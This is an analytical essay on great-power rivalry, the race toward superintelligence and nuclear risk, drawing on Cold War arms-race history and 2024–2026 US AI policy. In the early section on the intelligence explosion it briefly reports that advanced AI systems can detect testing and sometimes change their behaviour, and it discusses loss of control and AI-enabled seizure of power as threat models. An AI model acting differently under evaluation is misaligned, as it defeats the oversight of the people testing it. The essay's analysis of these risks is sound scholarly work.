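# Great-power rivalry, the race to superintelligence and the risk of nuclear war

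## The question and the ideas it needs

The United States, Russia and China are the three largest nuclear powers, and together they hold about nine-tenths of the world's usable nuclear warheads. They also compete in most other kinds of military technology and, in recent years, in artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States and China lead. One argument is that this rivalry will push military technology forward until one of the three builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Another is that nuclear war is the more likely catastrophe and may come first.

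The superintelligence claim is that rivalry between states causes the technology to be built, or at least to be built much sooner. Companies already pursue more capable AI for profit. If they would build superintelligence just as soon if governments were friendly, the claim is false even if superintelligence arrives.

The nuclear claim compares a nuclear war between the three powers, which would be a disaster in every case, with superintelligence, which might not be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers in a race to build superintelligence: a rival may win, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of the system. Some futures with superintelligence would avoid all three.

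Both claims can therefore be true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rivalry has a 50% chance of producing superintelligence within thirty years, that superintelligence would have a 20% chance of ending in disaster, and that nuclear war has a 15% chance over the same period. Disaster from superintelligence then has a 10% chance, so superintelligence is more likely than nuclear war, but nuclear war is the more likely catastrophe. If superintelligence had a 40% chance of ending in disaster, it would be the more likely catastrophe, at 20%. Two people can agree on every fact about the arms race and still disagree about the nuclear claim because they differ on how dangerous a superintelligence would be.

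Each event also changes the odds of the other. A nuclear war that wrecked chip factories and data centres could delay or prevent superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race could make nuclear war more likely by speeding up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and making each side unsure who is stronger. They acknowledge that advanced AI might also help keep the peace, for instance by monitoring arms control agreements or correcting the misperceptions that lead to war.

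The pace of the race may matter here too. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes differing views on this. Sarah Kreps sees most of the danger in a long period when states cannot tell what their rivals have, so she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's case depends on the race being open, but the competitive pressure that worries Brundage also gives competitors a reason to keep it closed.

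### From present AI to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Definitions differ in how capable the AI must be, and Rendall and colleagues require it to match the most competent people. The RAND collection's editors let each contributor choose a definition and found that most included performance at or above the human level, across a general range of tasks, with some autonomy. These differences help explain why a few researchers maintain that AGI already exists while many others expect it within a decade.

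Superintelligence is a much higher bar. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. The US government also uses the word for advanced AI in general, so an official who promises to win a superintelligence race may mean something far more modest.

The usual account of how AI might get from the lower bar to the higher one is an intelligence explosion, rapid and self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems build better AI systems. Engineers use an AI system to help design and train its successor, which is better at that job, so the next system comes sooner or improves by more. A similar loop can run through hardware if AI designs better chips or helps factories produce more of them. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the participants gave at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over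 ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which greater intelligence can speed up only to a limited extent.

As of late 2026 no superintelligence exists, and Rendall and colleagues call it "only a theoretical possibility". But AI coding agents, which write and run software with some independence, now play a crucial role in engineering new AI. Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. It is some evidence that the loop of AI helping to build better AI has started, though the loop could still slow down. Outsiders will also have trouble telling how far it has gone, because assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. The most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested, and they sometimes change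 their behaviour.

An intelligence explosion matters to military planners because it might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others. In an ordinary arms race, a side that is a few months behind has slightly worse weapons for a few months. If AI progress feeds on itself, a lead of a few months could grow until the other side can never catch up. Some analysts doubt that such a lead would last, since a rival's spies could steal the technology.

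### Deterrence and the three arsenals

A nuclear-armed state can protect itself against a stronger rival through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States get this ability mainly by making some of their weapons hard to find or destroy, for example by putting missiles on submarines or mobile launchers. Under mutual assured destruction, two rivals each have enough second-strike capability to destroy the other even if the other strikes first. This depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, so a state does not need to match its rival's total number of weapons.

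The estimates below are for January 2026 and come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The military stockpile excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantling. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| Country | Military stockpile | Deployed warheads | Direction of change |
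|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Up from 4,309 a year earlier, largely because of a re-estimate |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Unchanged over the year; slowly falling over a longer period |
| China | 620 | About 34, very uncertain | Up from 600 a year earlier, and likely to keep growing |

The American stockpile is continuing its long decline, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), but the number of weapons ready for use may soon rise. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes both American and Russian deployments as likely to increase. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are already on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

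China's numbers are the least certain of the three. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, can reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 warheads only by assigning as many as 160 to new missile silos. They think China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers. The Pentagon's projection of more than 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 appears to be based on extending the growth rate of 2019 to 2023.

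Earlier American projections give reason for caution. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that the Pentagon's forecast of a large increase in Russia's non-strategic weapons, which are mostly for shorter-range use, has not come true so far either.

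Leaders may act on a more alarming view. The New START treaty on American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026. In November, President Donald Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks. The next day Trump said that China would catch up with the United States within ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that China's expansion will bring parity. Even the 1,500 warheads that the Pentagon once projected for 2035 would be less than half the current American stockpile.

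The build-up seems to be improving China's ability to retaliate. The Pentagon estimates that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. China might then fire before the incoming warheads landed. That would protect its missiles from a surprise attack but leave very little time to check whether an alarm was false.

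American planners can read the same preparations as a threat. This is the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and so provoke a response. Tong Zhao, an expert on China's nuclear forces, attributes the build-up largely to a belief that perceived Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness, according to the news site Semafor. Advocates of a larger American force now cite China's new deployments as a reason to put more warheads on US missiles. The dilemma probably explains only part of this, because Zhao also describes a broader Chinese aim of undermining America's confidence in its dominance, which goes beyond self-protection.

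AI could make the dilemma worse, because a government that wanted to reassure its rivals about its AI programme would have little to show them. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, even if analysts disagree about how many warheads its missile carries, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a military system or serving office workers.

In the worst case, a state that expects to fall behind launches a preventive attack, which is an attack made to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though the rival is not about to attack. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would attempt one against an AI programme today. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that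 looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might accept such a risk again if it saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion in a rival's laboratories.

The risk of nuclear war depends heavily on whether AI could take away a rival's ability to retaliate. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND collection, argues that even AGI would not make a disarming first strike reliable. But Karl Mueller's chapter in the same volume points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may attack anyway.

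### Four links from rivalry to superintelligence

Rivalry between states will produce superintelligence only if four conditions hold: states believe that AI decides who holds power, they spend money because of that belief, the spending speeds up progress at the frontier (the most capable AI of the day), and nothing stops the process before it reaches superintelligence. Even if each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold only about 41% of the time. If any of them failed, commercial development could still produce superintelligence, but military rivalry would not be the explanation.

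The chain starts with a belief about AI strong enough to justify pursuing superintelligence in particular. Plenty of evidence shows that American leaders believe AI matters. Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but a leader who only wanted better drones, larger exports or a stronger economy could say the same. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence. If they are right, it is not clear that one of the two leading AI powers holds the belief the chain requires.

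A government can also believe that AGI is important without budgeting money to build it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, but the recommendation did not commit any money. The Trump administration has promised to win the AI race by removing regulatory barriers, which a government can do while leaving companies to pay for the computers.

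Where the money does appear, there is fairly good reason to expect it to buy progress, because for at least a decade developers have turned more data and computing power into steadily better AI. But armed forces may buy a great deal of software without advancing frontier AI. Nuclear command and control, for example, consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures by which states order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI mainly helps there with maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring.

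The process could still stop for many reasons. The technology might reach a limit, governments might agree to restrain it, or a rival might sabotage it. A war could also stop it, and Taiwan is an obvious place for one to start because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China disputes its status. The two claims are therefore linked, since a higher chance of nuclear war makes the race less likely to finish, and the losing side has more reason to fight when the race seems close to its end.

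## The race for atomic and hydrogen bombs

The nuclear arms race is the best-documented case of rivalry between states producing a new kind of weapon. Governments spent heavily on the bomb because they believed it would decide who held power, and they succeeded in building it. It is less clear how much of the bomb's development was due to rivalry alone, and why neither side developed it as far as physics allowed.

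### The Manhattan Project

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists in Britain and the United States feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Albert Einstein signed a letter in August 1939 warning President Franklin Roosevelt of this danger. The Manhattan Project, which began in 1942, cost about $2 billion at the prices of the time and employed around 130,000 people at its peak.

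Germany had no comparable bomb program. In 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and left the physicists with a small research effort. They never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, as Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did in December 1942. American intelligence officers learned how little progress the Germans had made from papers they captured in Strasbourg in November 1944.

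The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory when he heard that there was no German bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. The United States was still fighting Japan, and officials who had spent nearly $2 billion on the bomb wanted to finish it. Some leaders were also thinking about rivalry with the Soviet Union. In *Churchill and the Soviet Union, 1945–55*, Ruane (2023) writes that news of the test delighted Winston Churchill because the bomb would "redress the balance with the Russians".

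The United States therefore started the project because of a mistaken belief about its German rival, and continued after learning that the belief was wrong. The American lead was short. Stalin ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, spies at Los Alamos supplied him with a design, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb in August 1949. That was far sooner than American officials had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*.

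### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led American officials to consider a much more powerful weapon, the "super" or hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build it. The General Advisory Committee (1949), under J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised against it, and none of the eight members present wanted to give the weapon high priority.

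In 1949, the General Advisory Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, though only full-scale tests could show whether a design worked. Once a design worked, engineers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding cheap deuterium, as long as the bomb could still be delivered. Six members wanted an unconditional promise never to build the weapon. They argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from making one, and that the United States could respond to a Soviet attack with its existing atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought other countries could probably detect a test, so the pledge might work even without inspectors.

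The advisers did not oppose the arms race as a whole. In the same report, they asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for greater efforts to make atomic weapons for battlefield use.

President Harry Truman overruled them in January 1950. The first American hydrogen device exploded in November 1952 with a force of about 10 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT), but it was far too heavy to use as a weapon. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 0.4 megatons that relied partly on fusion. The American test Castle Bravo reached 15 megatons in March 1954. According to the General Advisory Committee's minutes, which put the yield at 14 megatons, the designers had expected between two and eight, and the fallout raised very serious problems. The Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

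A pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb would probably not have held Stalin back. Soviet physicists had been working on one since 1948, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But the United States might have lost little by trying. In November 1952 it tested an ordinary fission bomb of half a megaton, which was more powerful than the weapon the Soviets tested the following year. If Truman had waited for a Soviet test before starting, the Soviets would probably have led by a year or two in the largest bombs, but the United States would still have had a much bigger arsenal.

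### How the stockpiles grew

When Truman approved the hydrogen bomb, he also ordered a review of American strategy. The National Security Council's resulting paper, *NSC 68*, warned that the Soviet Union could deliver a surprise atomic attack within four or five years, and called for a large military build-up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* notes that the government had not formally approved the paper when the Korean War began in June 1950. The war released the money, which the Soviet bomb alone had not done, and American defence spending more than tripled in three years.

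The rounded figures below include warheads in storage. Those for the Soviet Union are Western estimates.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 12,000 |
| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000 |

The world total of nuclear warheads peaked in 1986 at roughly 70,000. A Brookings Institution audit published in 1998 put American spending on nuclear weapons since 1940 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. About 7% of that paid for making the bombs, while more than half went on the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carried them and the forces that operated them.

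Rivalry made large nuclear arsenals acceptable, but their size also owed a good deal to military lobbying, domestic politics and long lists of targets. The two sides were not simply responding to each other's numbers. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The American Prospect (1994) describes how satellite photographs disproved it. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles in place. The United States had 185 and over 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs. Kennedy knew this, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The American stockpile peaked in 1967 and then shrank, while the Soviet one kept growing for almost twenty years.

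### Where the two sides stopped

The advisers of 1949 were right that a hydrogen bomb has no natural upper limit on its power. In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded one of about 50 megatons, using a design that could have reached 100. Neither side made bombs that large a regular part of its forces. As missiles became more accurate, they could destroy the same targets with smaller explosions, and typical yields fell. The two sides stopped seeking larger bombs when the extra power was no longer useful, although much larger ones were possible. Superintelligence might have no similar stopping point, because a government may always be able to use a more capable system.

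Governments abandoned other weapons too. The United States spent about fifteen years and $1 billion on a nuclear-powered bomber before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. A nuclear-powered cruise missile was cancelled in 1964. Ordinary long-range missiles did both jobs better. President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly expanded its own programme, which shows that a state can leave an arms race but its rival may not follow.

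The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Washington and Moscow more willing to negotiate. In 1963 Moscow told the Chinese Communists that "The atomic bomb does not respect the class principle", as quoted in Encyclopedia.com's entry on *Arms Control*. That June the two superpowers agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals, and in August they joined Britain in a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They continued to test underground and design new warheads.

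Rivalry with China also gave Kennedy a reason to seek a test ban with the Soviet Union. He told the National Security Council in January 1963 that the ban's main purpose was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb, as Burr and Richelson (2000) report in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

The 1972 treaty on missile defence is better evidence that rivals can limit themselves. It allowed each side two defended sites, later cut to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would lose its second-strike capability unless it built more missiles. Both governments accepted that their cities would stay exposed. However, the accompanying agreement on offensive missiles limited launchers but not warheads, so each side put several warheads on a single missile. The Soviet stockpile more than tripled between 1970 and 1986.

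### The preventive attacks that never came

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some people wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared. In April 1948 Churchill, then out of office, urged the American ambassador in London to support an ultimatum that the United States would raze Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union left Berlin and eastern Germany. He believed war would become certain once Stalin had the bomb, but that Stalin would give way if threatened before then. In his letter to Washington, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Under Secretary*, Douglas (1948) agreed that the Soviets respected only resolve but mentioned the plan's "practical infirmities".

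The idea also had American supporters. According to the military historian Gentile, it influenced post-war planning, though leaders often spoke of it cryptically because it conflicted with an American ideal of never striking first. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned him.

An attack might also have failed. According to the historian Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that atomic strikes on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. *NSC 68* said that American atomic forces could deliver "a powerful blow" and open the way to victory in a long war, but it recommended "means short of war". Under Dwight Eisenhower, the National Security Council ruled out preventive war as unacceptable to the United States and its main allies.

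By the time the American arsenal was large enough to destroy the Soviet Union, Soviet bombers could reach America's allies. The Soviet test shook Churchill, and Ruane describes how the prospect of hydrogen bombs falling on London turned him into an advocate of peaceful coexistence.

American officials considered attacking China in much more detail. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to force it to accept a test ban, including sabotage, a blockade, air strikes on its nuclear plants and a tactical nuclear weapon. They doubted that force would work without Soviet help. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the Chinese programme with the Soviet ambassador in May but made no progress. According to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), a diary entry about a White House meeting that June mentions an "accidental drop" on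 Chinese nuclear sites, but the official published record omits the passage.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did much to weaken the case for attacking China's nuclear facilities. He expected a nuclear China to behave cautiously, and he warned that an attack might miss some facilities, that China could rebuild those destroyed, and that the political damage would last for years. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked unilateral attack, as Burr and Richelson (2001) report in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. The president was running for election and did not want the war in Vietnam to spread to China. China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October.

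China's first nuclear test showed that American analysts had misunderstood the programme. They had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium. They had judged the enrichment plant at Lanzhou too small to make weapons-grade uranium, months before it made enough for a bomb. Burr and Richelson conclude that Robert Johnson's forecast of a cautious China was far more accurate than Kennedy's fears, and that attacking China's nuclear sites would have done far more harm than good. The Soviet Union threatened those sites during the border fighting of 1969, but historians do not know whether it meant to attack them.

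In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz takes the fact that the United States did not strike Moscow in the 1950s as evidence that it would not attack a China that was catching up in AI. That seems reasonable, but in each of these cases the state considering an attack was the stronger one and could safely wait. In an AI race, the losing government might be the more desperate one.

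### Arms races and war

The American-Soviet arms race ended without a direct war between the two countries, though false alarms and the Cuban missile crisis brought them closer to one than either wanted. Studies of more cases disagree on how often arms races lead to war. Michael Wallace, a political scientist, reported in 1979 that 23 of 28 serious disputes between great powers ended in war when they followed an arms race, compared with 3 of 71 when they did not. Critics objected that he had counted each pair of countries in the world wars separately, so a few large wars accounted for most of the wars in his data. Paul Diehl's 1983 recount found that only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that most of the wars had no such build-up before them.

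Even a strong correlation between arms races and war would not show that arms races cause war, because states also arm when they expect to fight. Susan Sample later found that build-ups made disputes more likely to escalate before 1945 but not afterwards, and nuclear deterrence is a plausible reason. If so, the absence of this effect since 1945 depends on each side being able to retaliate.

Charles Glaser, who studies the causes of arms races, argues that many of them wasted money, worsened relations and made war more likely. He thinks racing can still make sense when attack is easier than defence, or when a new technology makes the leading country's existing weapons obsolete. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence could argue that AI meets both conditions.

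### How an AI race would differ

Governments paid for the bomb and were its only customers. The advisers wrote in 1949 that the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseen use outside war, so a government could end the work by cutting its funding. AI has a large commercial market, so cutting public funding would not stop its development, and any agreement between states would have to restrain companies too.

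Missiles were also easier to count. Satellites showed within about a year that the missile gap did not exist, and the 1972 agreements relied on each side checking the other from space. Analysts could still badly misjudge what happened inside a factory, as the Chinese case shows, and data centres pose the same problem.

The most important difference between the nuclear race and a race to superintelligence may be what the second country gains. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States and still built a force that could retaliate, as China did later with a far smaller arsenal. The second country to reach superintelligence might gain nothing if the first had gained a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz doubts that AI would give either side such an advantage soon. He thinks a race could instead end in a stand-off like the Cold War, with both countries less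 safe than before.

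## The American proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that makes one of the best-known cases that the first country to build superintelligence would win everything. The essays reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. Five months later a commission advised Congress to start a Manhattan Project for AI, and in 2025 President Trump compared a science programme to the Manhattan Project. But nearly all the money for the most advanced AI still comes from private companies, so it is doubtful that military rivalry is funding its progress.

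### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027, followed by an intelligence explosion that would give the AGI's owner billions of automated scientists and engineers. He thought that if they worked on weapons, they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be enough to win a war easily.

Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

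A century of progress in ten years is ten times the normal speed. At that speed, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which matches the gap in the Gulf War. A one-year lead, the lower end of his range, equals only ten years, so matching that gap would require progress at no less than twenty times the normal speed.

The new technology would also have to reach the armed forces, whereas in 1991 the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. Aschenbrenner expects robots to solve this problem by building factories and more robots, so that the leading economy grows by tens of per cent a year. He also thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if a superintelligence could disable a rival's forces by hacking them. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but he believes superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent too. James Fearon disputes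 this.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought American companies were well ahead but could easily lose their lead. China could make AI chips that cost two to three times as much as American ones for the same performance, and in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal the best algorithms or the trained models themselves, because security at American laboratories was poor. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could stay in power permanently, since robot soldiers and police would never rebel.

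He accepts that people might lose control of superintelligence, but sees this as another reason to race. A two-year lead, unlike a two-month lead, would let a country stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make its systems safer. He considers a treaty "fanciful" because a government that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argues, because each side kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by cheating.

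In his plan, the United States offers China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology. In return, the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

This last step is probably the weakest. It would give China a reason for a preventive attack, and Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a war and then either intimidate the Chinese government or overthrow it with acceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

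Aschenbrenner cites as a precedent the agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which he credits to American leadership. But when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, while it alone had the bomb, the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union later helped write the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, after five countries had tested nuclear weapons. This suggests that the Soviet Union was more willing to agree once it had a large arsenal.

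### What Washington has ordered

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has a mandate to report on the security effects of trade with China (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). Its first recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress "establish and fund" a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before anyone else. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) defines AGI as AI that would surpass the best human minds at every task. Most people would call that superintelligence, or something close to it, so the proposal does aim at superintelligence.

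The Commission suggested two main ways to carry out the project. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defence would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for American defence orders, which suppliers must fill before all others. The programme could then have obtained chips or electrical equipment ahead of ordinary customers. The recommendation did not name a sum, and only Congress could act on it. The journalist Garrison Lovely complained in The Obsolete Newsletter that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

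A year later Trump signed an executive order calling for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It tells the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train AI models for particular sciences, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and run experiments.

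The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 90 days to find out what computing power it could use. By August 2026 the department was supposed to try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one problem. The order provided no new money and made the work "subject to available appropriations", which means Congress would have to pay for it. McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics that the department aimed to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years.

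Genesis could still bring superintelligence closer. Better chips would speed up AI development, and the order also calls for a "dramatic acceleration" in AI itself. But the Commission wanted the government to pay companies to build AGI, while Trump asked a government department to use AI for research. The Manhattan Project existed to make one product, and Genesis has no comparable one.

Trump's statements in 2026 were more ambitious than his orders. In September he played down calls to slow AI development and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there, but these remarks came with no funding and no order to build superintelligence. His administration also allowed the American company Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the government has not consistently been racing.

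### What the Pentagon buys

On 9 January 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises them for military contractors. The main memorandum, from Secretary Pete Hegseth, is headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026).

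Hegseth wanted the armed forces to experiment more with AI models and to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using them. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), he also wanted to direct military investment towards existing American strengths such as computing power, start-ups and capital markets. The strategy began with seven projects, each with a single person in charge and a tight schedule. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, lists them by name. Among them, Swarm Forge develops ways of fighting with AI, Agent Network applies AI agents to planning and managing battles, and GenAI.mil gives the department's staff access to commercial chatbots.

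The strategy describes a race to use AI that companies are already building. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Hegseth as writing that the race was "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". He also wrote that the United States must extend its lead in "integrating this technology", and he told the department to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. On this account, commercial progress mainly drives military competition, but the superintelligence claim depends on the influence running the other way.

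In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The contracts total at most $800 million. The Pentagon's total spending on AI is hard to establish because AI is part of many other programmes. For the 2026 fiscal year, it asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

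Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, largely on data centres and the equipment inside them. That is about thirty times the Pentagon's request for autonomous systems and 500 times the maximum value of the four AI contracts. The companies planned to invest far more in 2026, so military spending on AI could grow several times over and still be a small part of the total.

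The comparison is rough because much of the companies' investment pays for running existing services, and most of the money for autonomous systems buys aircraft and boats. A small military contract may also be worth more to a company than its price if it leads to other government work. But there is little sign that frontier AI development would slow much without the Pentagon's money.

### The dispute with Anthropic

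The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, partly tests how much a leading AI company depends on military demand. Anthropic had one of the four contracts and says that in 2024 it became the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. Military and intelligence agencies reportedly used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and carry out cyber operations.

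During contract talks in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

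Hegseth made the designations under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged both. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company, finding that its products were not a meaningful threat to national security and that the government had retaliated unlawfully (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

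The courts reached different results because the laws have different requirements. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case applies only to a supplier with a bad motive, and neither court found that Anthropic had one. The appeals court held that the other law requires only a reasonable belief that a product is risky. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate in battle.

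The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court still upheld the designation because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, warning that the decision could let the government punish American companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026).

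Anthropic kept developing frontier AI after it lost the Pentagon's approval. By June it had new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which worried the government enough that it restricted their export for 18 days. In November the company sold shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so a Pentagon contract worth at most $200 million was a very small part of its prospects. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

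This is only a partial test, because the break was incomplete. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, and the publicity brought Claude many new users. Other AI companies could also take Anthropic's place. By May, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems.

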